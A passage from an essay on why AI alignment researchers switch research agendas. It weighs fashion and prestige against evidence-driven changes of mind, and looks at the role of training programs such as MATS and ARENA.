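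Daniel Tan left mechanistic interpretability to study models' goals and beliefs. He has since worked on inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't become generally inclined to misbehave. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud also work on this method.

In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, a former MIRI research associate gave a reason that none of the five explanations covers. This person had joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, found less of it than expected, and was overwhelmed by constant emails about saving the world while also working at Google. In a remark quoted in the 2025 map, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, similarly says that over a decade he saw research partners start with a common project and drift apart because of deep disagreements "in matters of taste". If that is common, some trainees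 would leave their mentor's agenda even in a field with stable funding and no new results.

Published accounts are a biased sample, because researchers who moved for a good argument have more reason to write about it than those who moved for a salary. Hardly anyone admits to following a crowd. The closest to an admission came from another commenter on the retrospective, who described much of their own writing from the 2010s as "parrotting other people" and no longer agrees with it. They had copied the community's older views, which were sceptical of building powerful AI. Fashion may explain why some people took up the founders' ideas as well as why others dropped them.

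### Whether programs make the field uniform

Some critics think that training programs make researchers more alike and reward quick experiments. Ngo objects that most alignment research no longer aims at new scientific concepts and has turned to engineering instead. He also blames the pursuit of prestige. His counterexample is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's online fan fiction, which Ngo thinks was far better at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment.

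The short length of the programs partly supports the criticism. In twelve weeks, a fellow can fine-tune a model and write up the results, but could spend the whole time learning the mathematics behind an agenda like Kosoy's. The organizer of a five-week program on the hard, theoretical part of alignment ran into this problem. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports enough interest, with 298 applicants, about half of whom had doctorates. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program*, another version of the post, explains that the organizer expected to write the study guides for each track quickly, but each required so much reading and preparatory mathematics that they delayed the start. A program with little time will tend to pick a subject that already has good teaching material, such as interpretability.

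One reply is that shared skills make it easier to change agendas. Tan went from studying a model's internals to changing how it trains, and Bloom from building interpretability tools to auditing models. ARENA could add emergent misalignment and AI control to its course within a year or so because participants already knew how to train and probe a language model. But these skills mostly help people move between kinds of experiments on language models. They would not help much with a proof about ideal agents, so researchers could change topics easily while the field stayed uniform in the way Ngo dislikes.

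Training programs also support unfashionable work. In winter 2024–25, MATS gave 13% of its places to its agency track. On the 2025 list, organizations in agent foundations and value learning have 11 of about 600 researchers, or 2%. The categories don't match exactly, but MATS appears to train more people for this kind of work than the field employs. Dovetail, a group of about five people, also runs a fellowship specifically for agent foundations. If alumni of such streams are working on evaluations a few years later, the small number of theory jobs is a more likely cause than the program.

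The critics and their opponents also disagree about whether quick experiments are worse. Some defend them by arguing that practice often comes before theory, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. Another commenter on Ngo's retrospective replied that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, though he agreed that theory and practice had helped each other. The case for experiments also depends on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives gradually, researchers can correct mistakes as they find them, and work on current models is a sensible way to prepare.

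### Fashion or a justified change of mind

Researchers often make the same choices whether they are following fashion or good reasons, as with emergent misalignment. The 2025 map lists it as a new agenda, already with 17 papers and posts. People took it up after a surprising result that was easy to repeat, which is how researchers should respond to evidence, but also after a well-known group had made it famous. A list of papers and dates can't show which of these mattered to each researcher.

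The larger shift to language models has the same ambiguity. One commenter thought events had "resoundingly vindicated" the people who bet on prosaic AGI, the idea that advanced AI would come from scaling up ordinary machine learning. Ngo accepts that the prediction was right, but he argues that prosaic AGI was also a research strategy. He says the success of language models doesn't show that experimenting on them is the way to make AI safe. When the commenter named singular learning theory and computational mechanics among the areas of real progress, Ngo answered that nobody had promoted these as prosaic alignment and that neither requires hands-on work with language models. On his view, someone who moved after ChatGPT could have been right about which systems matter and still have copied other people's opinion of how to study them.

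*Have we already lost?* judges the same period differently, concluding that none of the ambitious technical agendas has "really paid off in a massive way". It counts ambitious mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory among these agendas. That would justify leaving them only if the alternatives had done better by the same standard, and the post doesn't compare them.

The best evidence that a change of mind was justified is a prediction that someone made beforehand and then saw fail. Nanda's team has one, about classifiers built from sparse autoencoders. Most of the alumni in these tables have no such record, and where one exists, it is evidence only about the people who ran the test. Someone who dropped sparse autoencoders because of that team's disappointing results was both copying a prestigious group and responding sensibly to its findings.
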